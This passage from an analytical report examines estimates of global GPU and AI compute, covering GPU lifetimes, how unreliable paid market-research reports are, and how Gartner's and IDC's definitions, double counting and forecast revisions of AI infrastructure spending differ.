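The best guess also implies that a dollar bought about 42 billion FLOP/s in 2022. An A100, at $12,000 and 0.32 H100e, provides about 13 billion 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, assuming speed halves each time the number of bits doubles. The trend weights every GPU model equally, regardless of sales, so cheap gaming cards count as much as the data-centre chips that accounted for a growing share of spending. Epoch AI later weighted chips by spending and found an improvement of about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

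Comparing the 2016 and 2023 estimates is also a poor way to measure growth because their price assumptions conflict. Extending the later price trend back to 2015 gives about $0.17 per GFLOP/s, while AI Impacts used $3 in 2016. If the lower price is right, the 2016 method greatly underestimated the capacity bought with each dollar actually spent on GPUs.

### Gaming and integrated GPUs

An integrated GPU shares a chip or package with a computer's main processor. AI Impacts inferred from a sample of Global Market Insights' 2022 report that the firm counted integrated GPUs, including those in Apple's devices. AI Impacts worried that its own total would be much too low if the firm had left them out. Including them is a greater problem for forecasting AI, because they were the largest part of the market in 2019, according to Allied Market Research's *Graphic Processing Unit Market Growing at 33.6%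 CAGR* (2025), and hardly anyone trains large models on them.

Integrated GPUs also have no separate price. A firm that estimates their revenue has to assign them part of the price of a processor or a phone, and the estimate depends on how it chooses that part. Converting that revenue to FLOP/s using the price-performance of graphics cards doesn't give a meaningful number.

Some of the spending may not have been on hardware. The title of the 2019 Global Market Insights report that AI Impacts used lists services among its categories. Spherical Insights' *Global Graphic Processing Unit Market Size, Share, and COVID-19 Impact Analysis* (2023) gives a figure of $38.4 billion for 2022, including software and services, which is close to Global Market Insights' figure.

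Epoch AI's chip counts give a rough idea of how much of the 2023 total was AI hardware. If AI chip capacity grew 3.3-fold a year to reach 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it was about 0.56 million H100e at the end of 2022, or about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 32 bits. That is 7% of AI Impacts' best guess. The TPU figure, which is under 1% of the whole estimate, would be about 5% of the capacity in AI chips.

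People do some AI work on gaming cards, so 7% isn't exactly the AI share. But a series that grows by 68% a year and consists mostly of other hardware is a poor guide to one that more than triples.

In December 2024 AI Impacts added a note that its figures probably reflect maximum rather than typical performance. They therefore overstate the capacity available to users, but not the growth in that capacity if the gap between maximum and typical performance stays constant.

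### How long GPUs last

AI Impacts based its six-year mean on a website's anecdotal claims that GPUs last five years under heavy use and seven or more under moderate use. It based its three-year mean on *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020), which it cited as showing that data-centre GPUs usually last around three years. The paper analysed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU service on Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019.

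The Titan data don't support that reading. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) models the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016. Only 4,220 (22%) failed before their records ended. Many of those failures came at around 3.5 years, which may be where the three-year figure comes from, but the ages at which those GPUs failed reveal little about how long the other 15,099 would have lasted.

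Silver sulfide also caused many of the failures by corroding a resistor on the GPUs' circuit boards from 2016, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's research summary, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. Heat contributed too, as cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet and GPUs higher up failed sooner. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the study's survival curves as showing that over 95% of GPUs in the bottom cage, the coolest of the three in each cabinet, still worked after three years. After six years, that share ranged from over 60% to more than 90%, depending on a GPU's position in its group of four. AI Impacts' lower-bound distribution has half of all GPUs failing by year three and nearly all by year six.

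Titan's GPUs used less power than today's, so newer chips might wear out faster. Tom's Hardware reported that an unnamed Google architect expected data-centre GPUs to last only one to three years. Goedecke traced the claim to an anonymous investor's social-media post, which quoted what looks like a paid interview. He cited as counterevidence Google's statement that eight-year-old TPUs were still running at full use, and a remark by the head of Amazon's cloud division in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in reporting long lifetimes, but they also know how many chips they have scrapped.

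Even a higher failure rate doesn't imply that chips last only three years. SpaceDaily cites an annual failure rate of 9% from a Meta study of its Llama model. If that rate held every year and Meta could repair none of the failed chips, about half would still be working after seven years.

Many hardware studies count errors, from which a GPU often recovers. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a typical example, covers 11 months and 150 million GPU-hours on Meta's A100s, and its failure rates measure interruptions to jobs. Such errors still reduce usable capacity. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui (2025) projected from a smaller machine that large systems would need 5–20% more GPUs than their jobs require, to cover for nodes that are down.

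Owners may also retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* describes a data centre with a fixed power supply, where an old chip uses electricity with which a newer one could earn more revenue. Goedecke compares the B100 with the A100, and says the B100 reportedly draws twice the power and does five times the work. Such comparisons are behind a dispute over how companies account for depreciation. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry estimated large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro thought such fears were overstated. Nvidia defends a chip life of four to six years.

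### What lifetimes do to the stock

The effect of chip lifetime on the world's stock of compute depends on how fast purchases grow. The next table applies AI Impacts' two lifetime distributions to purchases whose computing capacity grows at a steady rate, and it gives the stock as a multiple of the latest year's purchases.

| Growth in yearly purchases | Stock, mean life 3 years | Stock, mean life 6 years | Increase |
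|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.04 | 5.02 | 65% |
| 68%, as in the reconstruction | 1.93 | 2.35 | 22% |
| Tripling | 1.39 | 1.50 | 8% |

With tripling, the increase is larger than the 4% that fixed lifetimes of three and six years would give, because AI Impacts' three-year distribution already removes a quarter of chips by age two. It is still no larger than the 5–20% of spare GPUs in Cui's projection. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and Epoch AI finds that older generations of these chips tend to supply less than half of the cumulative total about four years after their introduction. An error in the lifetime therefore matters much more when estimating the stock of all GPUs in 2023 than when estimating the stock of AI chips today.

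### Testing the market figures

Publishers' estimates of the size of the GPU market in 2023 differ widely. Mordor Intelligence's *Graphics Processing Unit (GPU) Market Revenues to Reach USD 172.08 billion* covers laptops and vehicles as well as AI. Fortune Business Insights' *Graphic Processing Unit (GPU) Market Size, Share & Industry Analysis* includes integrated GPUs, and AnalystView Market Insights' *Graphics Processing Unit Market* includes smartphones. Global Market Insights published a new figure in *Graphics Processing Unit (GPU) Market Opportunity, Growth Drivers, Industry Trend Analysis*. Gartner (2024) estimated a much narrower category, separate GPUs for data centres.

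| Company | 2023, billions | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | $13.1 | Separate data-centre GPUs |
| Mordor Intelligence | $41.8 | GPUs for all uses |
| Fortune Business Insights | $48.4 | Separate, integrated and hybrid GPUs |
| Global Market Insights | $52.1 | GPU market |
| AnalystView Market Insights | $66.9 | GPUs, including those in smartphones |
| Nvidia, reported sales | $49.4 | Data-centre computing ($39.0) and gaming ($10.4), year to January 2024 |
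| AMD, reported sales | $6.2 | Gaming segment: console chips and graphics cards |

The four broad estimates differ by a factor of 1.6. Nvidia and AMD together reported $55.6 billion in these lines of business, which exceeds three of the four estimates for the whole market even without Intel, Apple or the makers of phone chips. The comparison is inexact because Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes boards and complete systems, and its fiscal year ends a month after the calendar year. Those differences might explain the shortfall in the Global Market Insights estimate, but they could explain Mordor's only if Nvidia's sales included a great deal besides GPUs.

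The market-size reports are even less reliable for growth rates. Global Market Insights' figure rose by at most $12 billion between 2022 and 2023, while Nvidia's total revenue rose by $34 billion, from $27.0 billion to $60.9 billion, mostly because of AI. The 2022 figure was large enough to plausibly include Nvidia's sales, but a model of compute built on the market reports would still have missed most of the largest change in the industry.

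Nvidia reported $102.2 billion in sales from data-centre computing alone in the year to January 2025, more than every estimate of the whole GPU market for 2024. Fortune Business Insights put the market at $65.8 billion, up from its earlier projection of $61.6 billion, and Arizton's *Global Graphics Processing Unit (GPU) Market Research Report 2025* put it at $70 billion. Jon Peddie Research, which specialises in graphics chips, expected more than $98.5 billion, according to Dow (2024) in *Summary report on the worldwide total GPU market*. Its count included GPUs in televisions, cars and robot vacuum cleaners.

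### How publishers make and sell the reports

Buyers can't easily find out where such figures come from because the methods are behind a paywall. Global Market Insights charges $4,850 to $8,350 for its 200-page GPU report. A former employee of a large publisher of such reports described the work to IPVM, a security-industry trade publication, for its *Inside Look Into Scam Market Research* (2019). The former employee said an analyst takes an older figure from a firm such as Gartner, say $100 for 2015, and raises it by an assumed growth rate to $125 for 2019 and $180 for 2024. The analyst then splits the total into segments with little or no evidence, and a few interviewees confirm the numbers in return for free summaries and discounts.

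The same source said that most buyers are middle managers who need an outside number for a presentation, and that they can negotiate the price down to $1,000 or $2,000. The source also said that 1–2% of the reports are based on sincere research. The source is anonymous and didn't name any GPU report, so these claims don't prove that any particular figure in the table is invented, but they do explain how a publisher could produce a GPU market estimate without looking at Nvidia's financial accounts.

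Sociologists who study the trade have looked mainly at better-known firms. Pollock and Williams, in *The Business of Expectations*, distinguish industry analysts' forecasts partly by how accountable the analysts are for them. If IPVM's source is right, publishers of mass-produced reports have very little accountability, because their customers seldom depend on the number being correct.

Agreement between publishers is weak evidence too. Valuates Reports' *GPU Market Size Will Reach USD 200.85 Billion By 2027* (2021) gives the same 2019 figure ($19.75 billion) and the same 2027 forecast ($200.85 billion) as Allied. Averaging the two would count one estimate twice. AI Impacts' six sources include two editions from Global Market Insights, so they represent at most five independent estimates, and perhaps fewer, because another source is a page from Statista, which republishes other firms' figures.

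A reader can find out much of this without buying a report. Searching for the exact figure turns up copies under other names. The free summary usually lists the segments, which show whether the total includes integrated GPUs, software or services. Older versions of the page show whether the publisher has revised its numbers. In August 2025, Allied was still advertising its 2019 figure for the entire market and its 2027 forecast, after Nvidia's annual revenue had grown to more than six times the 2019 figure.

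## Gartner and IDC: two figures for AI infrastructure in 2025

Gartner and IDC, which are much better known than most publishers of GPU market reports, differ by a factor of three on AI infrastructure spending in 2025. Gartner (2026) put worldwide spending at $976 billion, while IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026) gives a figure of $318 billion.

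Most of the gap comes from how the two firms define infrastructure. Gartner includes phones and PCs, and appears to count AI chips twice, once on their own and once as part of the machines that contain them.

### What each total contains

Gartner's total covers AI-optimised servers, the network equipment that connects them, AI processing semiconductors, devices, and AI-optimised infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is computing capacity rented from a cloud company. Its 2026 releases give only the combined total. Gartner (2025), published in September, gave separate amounts in a table that did not include network equipment.

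The largest item in that table was smartphones with generative AI, at $298 billion for 2025. AI-optimised servers came to $268 billion, AI chips to $209 billion, AI PCs to $90 billion and rented computing to $18 billion. Phones and PCs made up 44% of the hardware and rental total. Together they equal about half of the $788 billion that Gartner (2026) reported for all devices, so Gartner seems to count their whole price, including the screen, battery and camera.

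IDC's figure covers much less than Gartner's. IDC sells the definitions for its AI series for $7,500, but the public contents list shows only two kinds of hardware, servers and external storage systems. Servers accounted for nearly 98% of the spending in the last quarter of 2025. The list doesn't include phones, PCs, separately sold chips, rent or network switches. IDC (2025) covers switches in a separate series.

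The firms also define AI servers differently. Gartner counts servers with GPUs or other AI accelerators, while IDC classifies servers by what they run. Fernandez (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025*, lists the qualifying uses: platforms and software for developing AI, applications that mainly execute models, and traditional applications "with some AI functionality". The last category could include many ordinary servers, but its effect so far seems limited. Servers with a built-in accelerator made up 91.8% of AI server spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025).

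The remainder may be growing, since IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) describes rising AI demand for servers without GPUs, such as clusters that run finished models on ordinary processors. The article's figures don't show how large this demand is. IDC reports $53.0 billion of accelerated servers with ARM-type processors and $34.6 billion with x86 processors, the older standard. These add up to $87.6 billion, which is also its figure for all AI servers in that quarter, so nothing is left for servers without accelerators, perhaps because IDC used "accelerated" loosely.

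The table below compares the two totals. Gartner's server figure comes from Gartner (2026), which forecast in January that spending on AI-optimised servers would rise by 49% in 2026 and make up 17% of all AI spending. Those figures imply spending of about $288 billion in 2025, or between $280 billion and $300 billion allowing for rounding.

| 2025, billions | Gartner | IDC |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | $288 | $311 |
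| AI storage | Not listed | $7 |
| AI processing semiconductors | $209 | Not counted separately |
| Smartphones with generative AI | $298 | Not counted |
| AI PCs | $90 | Not counted |
| Rented AI computing | $22 | Not counted |
| Remainder: network equipment and revisions | $68 | Not counted |
| Total | $976 | $318 |

Gartner's amounts come from several editions of its forecast, so the remainder is only a rough estimate of spending on network equipment. IDC's split between servers and storage is based on applying its quarterly shares to the whole year.

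Both firms count AI servers, and IDC's figure for them is only 8% higher than Gartner's. Phones and PCs account for 59% of the gap between the two firms' totals, and the separate line for chips equals another 32% of it.

### A chip, the server that holds it and the rent

The eight-chip server priced earlier at $270,000 would appear once in IDC's series, at about that amount. Gartner's series could include $195,000 for the chips under semiconductors and another $270,000 for the complete server, for a total of $465,000. If a cloud company rented the server out, the rent would add to the IaaS line every year.

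Gartner does not deduct the overlap when it adds up its categories. The nine lines of the September 2025 table sum exactly to its published total for AI spending, $1,478.6 billion. Any adjustment would have to be within the individual lines, and Gartner does not describe one in its releases.

Gartner is unlikely to have left the price of accelerators out of its $268 billion server figure without saying so. If it had, the full cost of the servers would be more than $950 billion, because chips make up 72% of a server's cost at the prices in the example and the $268 billion would cover the other 28%. But Gartner put 2025 spending on all data-centre systems, including ordinary servers, storage and networking, at $496 billion.

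If the chip line instead left out every chip inside an AI server, the remaining chips would have cost $209 billion, more than half of what buyers paid for AI phones and PCs. Gartner would still be counting those chips twice, because it already includes the phones and PCs at what looks like their full price.

The simplest explanation is that most of the chips in the semiconductor line are also in the server line. The sizes roughly fit, since 72% of $268 billion is $193 billion, not far below the $209 billion for chips. They fit less well in 2024, when Gartner had $139 billion of chips and $140 billion of servers. Some of those chips probably went into other products or were waiting for assembly. The $496 billion comes from Gartner's general forecast of IT spending, which has no line for semiconductors and so counts chips only as part of finished products.

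The overlap from rent is much smaller. Gartner (2026) put AI-optimised IaaS at $21.5 billion in 2025, about 2% of its AI infrastructure figure. John-David Lovelock, the forecast's lead analyst, told CIO Dive that the companies providing most of this capacity were using it up themselves.

The rental category also looks too narrow to cover what AI developers pay. Gartner expects AI-optimised IaaS spending of $42.3 billion worldwide in 2026, an average of $10.6 billion a quarter. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Gartner probably counts much of the rent that developers pay in other categories, so this figure is a poor basis for estimating their compute.

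Excluding phones, PCs, separately counted chips and rent reduces Gartner's total from $976 billion to about $356 billion. The remainder is 12% more than IDC's total, and network equipment could account for the whole difference.

Gartner's data-centre systems category also avoids most of these problems, but it includes hardware unrelated to AI. Its $496 billion is therefore an upper limit on spending on AI hardware in data centres, not an estimate of it. AI servers, AI chips and rented computing in the September table add up to $495 billion, but the similarity is a coincidence. That total measures something different and, unlike the $496 billion, counts chips both separately and inside servers.

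IDC's series has no separate line for chips, so it can't count them twice, but it may miss some. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record*, explain that IDC's general server series treats a server as non-accelerated if its owner bought the accelerator from a chip company and installed it. The server maker's revenue would not include that accelerator either. The published rule doesn't settle how IDC counts servers when a cloud company buys the chips and pays a manufacturer to install them. If the manufacturer charges only for the other parts and the assembly, IDC would have to add the price of the chips to record the machine's full cost.

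### Revenue, spending and servers built to order

IDC measures server sales by vendor revenue and by the value of shipments. Vendor revenue is what server companies record for the machines and upgrades they sell, directly or through resellers. IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Grew 1.5% Year Over Year* includes processors, memory, cabinets, cables, disks and bundled software in vendor revenue. The value of shipments probably adds resellers' margins. IDC tells clients to use vendor revenue for claims about worldwide market share, but it lists value as the money measure for its AI series, so the $318 billion is closer to spending than to vendor revenue.

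The choice between market value and vendor revenue makes little difference for servers. IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Value Will Reach $366bn in 2025* gives a market value of $95.2 billion for the first quarter of 2025. A year later, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) gave vendor revenue of $94.1 billion for the same quarter. Some of this 1% difference may come from revisions. The difference would probably be larger for other equipment. IDC estimated in 2021 that about 60% of technology products reached buyers through distributors and other partners, according to Daily Research News Online's *IDC and GTDC Link for NA Distributor Tracker Launch* (2021).

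Servers are different because cloud companies order so many of them directly from the original design manufacturers (ODMs) that build them, rather than through a brand such as Dell. IDC calls these sales ODM Direct. They came to $89.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 53.9% of the server market (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*). IDC's *Worldwide Quarterly Enterprise Infrastructure Tracker* (2023) has separate categories for custom-built ODM servers and for hyperscalers as buyers. The AI series also covers ODM Direct sales.

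A series that left out ODM Direct orders would understate the size of the server market and overstate its recent growth. ODM Direct's share of server revenue fell from 64% in the first quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later, according to Seminara and Fernandez. Revenue from all other servers grew by 81% over that year, while the whole market grew by 30%.

Including ODMs is another possible source of double counting, because they also build machines that branded companies resell. The table of contents for IDC's server definitions lists sections on recognising vendors by brand and on attributing revenue. If IDC applies these rules consistently, it counts a Dell server built by an ODM once, as Dell's.

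Gartner states its server figures as end-user spending. For example, O'Connell (2025) projected in *Forecast Analysis* that end-user spending on AI-optimised servers would reach $461 billion in 2029. The figures include purchases by hyperscalers, which Gartner expected to make up more than 70% of spending on AI-optimised servers in 2025, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Gartner Forecasts US$202bn Spend on AI Servers in 2025*. Because hyperscalers account for so much of the spending and order from ODMs, Gartner must be counting ODM servers in some form.

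The semiconductor line is harder to describe as end-user spending. People who buy phones do not buy the processors separately, and most AI chips go to a server maker before they reach a cloud company. Gartner adds this line to the others, so its total combines manufacturers' purchases of chips with final buyers' purchases of the products that contain them.

### How the firms collect their data

Gartner (2026) bases its IT spending forecast on the sales of more than a thousand vendors. It adds secondary sources and primary research, which in this industry usually means interviews and surveys. Gartner compiles all of this into a database of market sizes and uses it to make its forecasts.

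IDC also starts with vendors and their products, and models the market from their sales. More than 50 analysts in different regions contribute to its infrastructure series every quarter. In North America, IDC has combined its own data with distributors' sales records since 2021. Fernandez describes the AI series as a "workloads based" view of the server and storage markets. This means that IDC first estimates how many servers people bought, then how many of them run AI.

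That second step requires judgement. A server with eight H100s is almost certainly for AI, but a server with ordinary processors could be used to prepare training data, process payroll or both, and its manufacturer may never know which. Gartner's equipment-based definition avoids this problem but misses AI work on ordinary servers. The two approaches still gave similar totals in 2025, with more than 90% of the AI server spending IDC counted going to accelerated machines.

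Public accounts can confirm only part of these estimates. IDC reports server revenue separately for Dell and Supermicro, which both publish accounts. But IDC combines all ODM Direct sales, more than half the market, into a single figure, which is harder for outsiders to check company by company.

IDC's published margin of error may make its totals look more precise than they are. IDC uses the margin to rank companies in servers and AI infrastructure, declaring a tie when two companies' market shares differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points, as it did for Lenovo and the Chinese server maker IEIT Systems in the last quarter of 2025. The 8% difference between Gartner's and IDC's figures is a better indication of how uncertain total spending on AI servers is, but even that may be too small, because both firms draw on many of the same companies' sales and could make the same mistakes.

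### Changing categories

In September 2025, Gartner put that year's spending on AI services at $283 billion. In January 2026, it put the same year's spending at $439 billion, 56% more. Buyers can't plausibly have spent that much more than expected in the last months of the year, so Gartner more likely widened its definition. It also reorganised the table in January, adding lines for cybersecurity and data and dividing software differently.

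Comparing the 2024 figure in the September table with the 2025 figure in the January table gives growth of 69% for AI services, whereas the September table alone gives 9%. The change also raised Gartner's forecast for growth in 2026 from 15% to 34%.

Gartner changed its categories again in September 2026, separating AI agents and assistants from other AI software and adding those sold to consumers, according to Kitson's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* (2026). This had little effect on the total. In the November figures, published in IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), the new line accounts for $30 billion of the $2,746 billion total for 2026.

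Some changes only move spending from one category to another. In its general IT forecast, Gartner reported $1,718 billion for IT services in 2025, then in July 2026 revised this to $1,492 billion and listed $222 billion for IaaS separately. The two new figures add up to $1,714 billion, so almost all of the 13% drop in services comes from the new category, and an analyst can repair the series by adding the two together. The AI services series is harder to repair because Gartner's tables don't show what it added.

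IDC's definitions have varied even more widely across its products. IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Spending Grew 20.7% Worldwide in 2021* (2022) put the "AI market" at $383 billion. Software made up more than $340 billion of it, but only 12.9% of that was for applications in which AI was essential. The rest was for applications that used AI but would still have worked without it, such as many programs for managing customers or company resources.

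Hardware made up $18.8 billion, or 5%, of the $383 billion total for 2021, including $15.6 billion of servers. The hardware segment is a much better match than the total for the later series, which gives $318 billion for 2025. Comparing hardware spending in 2021 with the 2025 figure implies growth by a factor of 17 in four years, or about a doubling every year. Using the 2021 total instead would wrongly suggest that AI spending had fallen by 17%. The growth estimate is approximate because IDC may have changed which servers it counts as AI-centric.

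### Which figure is closest to AI compute

Spending on AI servers comes closest to measuring purchases of AI compute. It leaves out phones and PCs, counts each chip once and includes the machines that hyperscalers order from ODMs. Gartner's category of AI-optimised servers fits this description, as does IDC's AI infrastructure series, which consists almost entirely of servers. IDC's series is easier to use because IDC has published annual and quarterly totals, while readers often have to find Gartner's server figure in the text of a release or work it out from percentages.

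Epoch AI's chip counts provide a rough check on the level of spending. If cumulative sales grew 3.3-fold a year to reach 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, about 14 million of those were sold in 2025. If chips made up 72% of IDC's AI server spending, they would have cost about $225 billion, or $16,000 per H100e. That is plausible because buyers were moving to chips with better price-performance than the H100, which cost $25,000. Dividing Gartner's $976 billion by the same 14 million H100e gives $70,000 each, nearly three times the price of an H100.

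Growth rates in 2025 ranged from 49% to 108%:

| Series | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IDC, AI infrastructure | 108% |
| Gartner, AI-optimised servers | 91% |
| IDC, servers of all kinds | 80% |
| Gartner, AI infrastructure | 52% |
| Gartner, AI processing semiconductors | 51% |
| Gartner, data-centre systems | 49% |

The AI infrastructure, server and semiconductor rates for Gartner come from the September 2025 table, when part of the year was still a forecast.

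If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the growth rule implies that new compute grew 2.7 times based on IDC's AI series, 2.5 times based on Gartner's AI servers and 2.0 times based on Gartner's AI infrastructure. Epoch AI estimated that new installed compute grew 2.7 times in 2025. Epoch AI also found a faster improvement of 49% a year when it weighted chips by spending, which raises the three results to 3.1, 2.8 and 2.3. Gartner's AI infrastructure total gives the lowest growth in either case because it includes AI phones, whose sales grew by only 22%.

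Gartner's and IDC's headline growth rates are closer than their spending totals. Gartner's AI infrastructure total for 2025 was three times IDC's, while IDC's growth factor was 1.37 times Gartner's. But if that difference in growth persisted for four years, it would compound to a factor of 3.5, more than the 2025 difference between their totals.

Gartner's and IDC's growth rates are likely to move closer together as servers become a larger part of Gartner's total. Servers made up 24% of that total in 2024 and 30% in 2025. In November 2026, Gartner forecast that spending on AI-optimised servers would reach $957 billion in 2027, or 40% of the total. For 2026, Gartner forecast in May that AI infrastructure spending would grow by 47%, and IDC forecast in July that it would grow by 56%.

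Even for servers, what to count depends on the question. According to Stolarski and colleagues, revenue from GPU servers grew by 28% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $87.4 billion. Revenue from servers with other accelerators, which include purpose-built and reprogrammable chips, more than tripled to $27.5 billion. Combined revenue grew by about 50%, and counting only GPU servers would miss slightly more than half of the increase in dollars.

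Rising prices also make it difficult to infer compute from spending. The average GPU server cost 43.6% more than a year earlier, and the number sold fell by 10.8%. If computing power per server stayed the same, buyers acquired 10.8% less GPU compute despite spending 28% more. If it rose in proportion to price, they acquired 28% more. IDC's vendors attributed the price increase mainly to memory prices and component shortages, but GPU servers also changed in design over the year. The change in compute could therefore lie between these two figures, or above both if the new designs offered more computing power per dollar.

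## How market-research forecasts and revisions have turned out

Market-research firms often put figures for past periods, estimates for the current year, and forecasts in the same table. In October 2025, for example, Gartner (2025) put spending on data-centre systems at $489,451 million in 2025 and $582,446 million in 2026. It gave both figures to the nearest million dollars, although the last quarter of 2025 had only just begun and the 2026 figure was entirely a forecast. A year later, Gartner had raised its 2025 figure by 3% and its 2026 figure by 51%.

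### IDC's forecasts for AI infrastructure

IDC has raised its long-range forecasts for AI infrastructure spending at every update since late 2024. In November 2024, IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Surpass the $100B USD Mark* forecast $107 billion for 2028. Three months later, IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Surpass the $200Bn USD Mark* (2025) more than doubled that forecast.

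| Release | Latest period measured | Long-range forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First half of 2024: $31.8 billion | $107 billion in 2028 |
| February 2025 | First half of 2024: $47.4 billion | $223 billion in 2028 |
| October 2025 | Second quarter of 2025: $82.0 billion | $758 billion in 2029 |
| February 2026 | Third quarter of 2025: $86 billion | $902 billion in 2029 |
| April 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2025: $89.9 billion | More than $1,000 billion in 2029 |
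| July 2026 | First quarter of 2026: $89.7 billion | $1,080 billion in 2029 |

In February 2025, IDC forecast that spending would reach $223 billion in 2028. Spending passed that amount in the first nine months of 2025. If IDC's July 2026 forecasts for 2026 and 2029 are right and spending grows steadily between those years, it will be about $830 billion in 2028, nearly four times the February 2025 forecast.

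The $758 billion forecast includes an extra year of growth, but this explains little of the increase from $223 billion. In February 2025, IDC expected spending to grow by no more than 35% a year in any major region, and one more year at that rate would have taken the forecast to about $300 billion. IDC attributed most of the larger changes in its October forecast to demand for accelerators in the United States. It had previously expected a slowdown in late 2025 and early 2026, but removed it from the forecast after reviewing the order pipelines of major vendors and buyers.

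IDC also underestimated the share of AI server spending that would go to servers with accelerators, which provide most AI compute. In November 2024 it forecast that this share would exceed 60% by 2028, and in February 2025 it raised the forecast to 75%. The share had already passed 90% by the second quarter of 2025.

The estimate for 2025, by contrast, was too high. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after the year ended, Fernandez projected a total of $334 billion. In April, IDC reported $318 billion. The difference was only 5%, but IDC had already published figures for three of the four quarters. If those figures did not change, IDC must have expected about $106 billion in the fourth quarter, 18% more than it later reported.

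IDC raised its 2029 forecast in the same release that lowered its 2025 figure. As a result, the implied growth rate from 2025 to 2029 rose from 28% a year in the February figures to 36% in the July figures. Someone who took only the growth rate from IDC would have had to raise their compute forecast substantially within six months, even though measured spending had come in below expectations.

### Gartner's forecast for data-centre systems in 2026

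Gartner raised its forecast for 2026 just as persistently. The next table shows the forecast from October 2025, the updates from February, April (Gartner, 2026) and July, and the October 2026 figures reported in *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (Gibson, 2026).

| Release | 2025, billions | 2026, billions | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $489 | $582 | 19.0% |
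| February 2026 | $496 | $653 | 31.7% |
| April 2026 | $506 | $788 | 55.8% |
| July 2026 | $506 | $822 | 62.5% |
| October 2026 | $506 | $879 | 73.8% |

The last figure for 2025 follows from the growth rate, because the October 2026 table starts with 2026.

This revision is hard to see in Gartner's forecast of total IT spending for 2026, which rose by only 5% over the year, from $6,084 billion to $6,391 billion. Data-centre systems accounted for $297 billion of the $307 billion increase. The forecast for 2025 was even closer. In January of that year, Gartner (2025) forecast a total of $5.61 trillion, within 1% of the figure it gave in July 2026. Gartner's forecasts of total IT spending can therefore be accurate even when its forecasts of the part that matters for AI are not.

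### New demand and higher prices

The revision to the 2025 figure explains little of the $297 billion increase in Gartner's 2026 forecast. Applying the original 19% growth rate to the revised 2025 figure gives $602 billion, which is only about $20 billion more than the original forecast. The rest of the increase comes from higher expectations for 2026. Estimating compute from the new forecast requires knowing whether Gartner came to expect more hardware or more expensive hardware.

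Gartner has not said how much of its revision came from larger purchases and how much from higher prices. The largest step, $135 billion, came between February and April 2026, when Gartner cited both purchases by hyperscalers and record price increases for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips. By October, according to Gibson, memory prices had more than doubled in twelve months. Gartner had warned in January 2025 that higher prices would absorb some or all of the growth in companies' IT budgets.

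Stolarski and colleagues reported IDC data showing that server revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 52.0% higher than a year earlier, while the number of servers sold rose by 15.4%. The average price therefore rose by about 32%. Some of that increase reflects a shift to more powerful machines, but the average price of servers without accelerators also rose by 33.5%, and their designs probably changed less.

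If all data-centre hardware had become 33.5% more expensive and Gartner had expected none of this in October 2025, its latest forecast of $879 billion would buy what $658 billion would have bought at the old prices. Higher prices would then account for about three quarters of the revision, and the expected amount of hardware would have risen by 13%. If the unexpected price increase were 10%, prices would account for about a quarter. The published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

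Gartner's forecasts for AI servers suggest that much of the increase in its forecast for data-centre systems was for other equipment. In January 2026, Gartner's figure for 2025 and its growth rate implied about $429 billion of spending on AI-optimised servers in 2026. By November, Gartner had raised this to $527.6 billion, citing demand for running models that was growing faster than expected. That increase of roughly $99 billion is less than half of the $226 billion that Gartner added to its data-centre systems forecast between February and October. An analyst who attributed the whole $226 billion to AI compute would overestimate how much the outlook for AI compute had changed.

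Still, higher prices can't have caused the revision without strong demand. Phones and PCs also contain memory, yet Gartner's October 2026 forecast for device spending in 2026 was only 1% higher than its forecast from a year earlier. Gartner said in February that expensive memory was discouraging people from replacing their devices. Data-centre spending rose because buyers kept buying at the higher prices.

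### Restated quarters

IDC also revises its figures for past periods. The clearest case is the first half of 2024, which IDC put at $31.8 billion in November 2024 and $47.4 billion in February 2025, an increase of 49%. The revision raised growth from a year earlier from 37% to 97%. IDC's figure for the first half of 2023 changed little, from $23.2 billion to $24.1 billion, based on the growth rates in the two releases.

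A new definition probably doesn't explain the $15.6 billion increase, because IDC cites the same two definition documents in both releases. Based on the published shares, accelerated servers accounted for about $15.1 billion of it. IDC had probably missed almost half of the accelerated servers bought for AI in those six months, when the market was expanding faster than it ever had.

The figures for 2025 contain a smaller discrepancy. In July 2026, IDC reported $89.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, a rise of 33.1%, which implies $67.4 billion a year earlier. But subtracting the other three quarters, as IDC first published them, from the 2025 total leaves less:

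$318 billion − $82.0 billion − $85.8 billion − $89.9 billion = $60.3 billion

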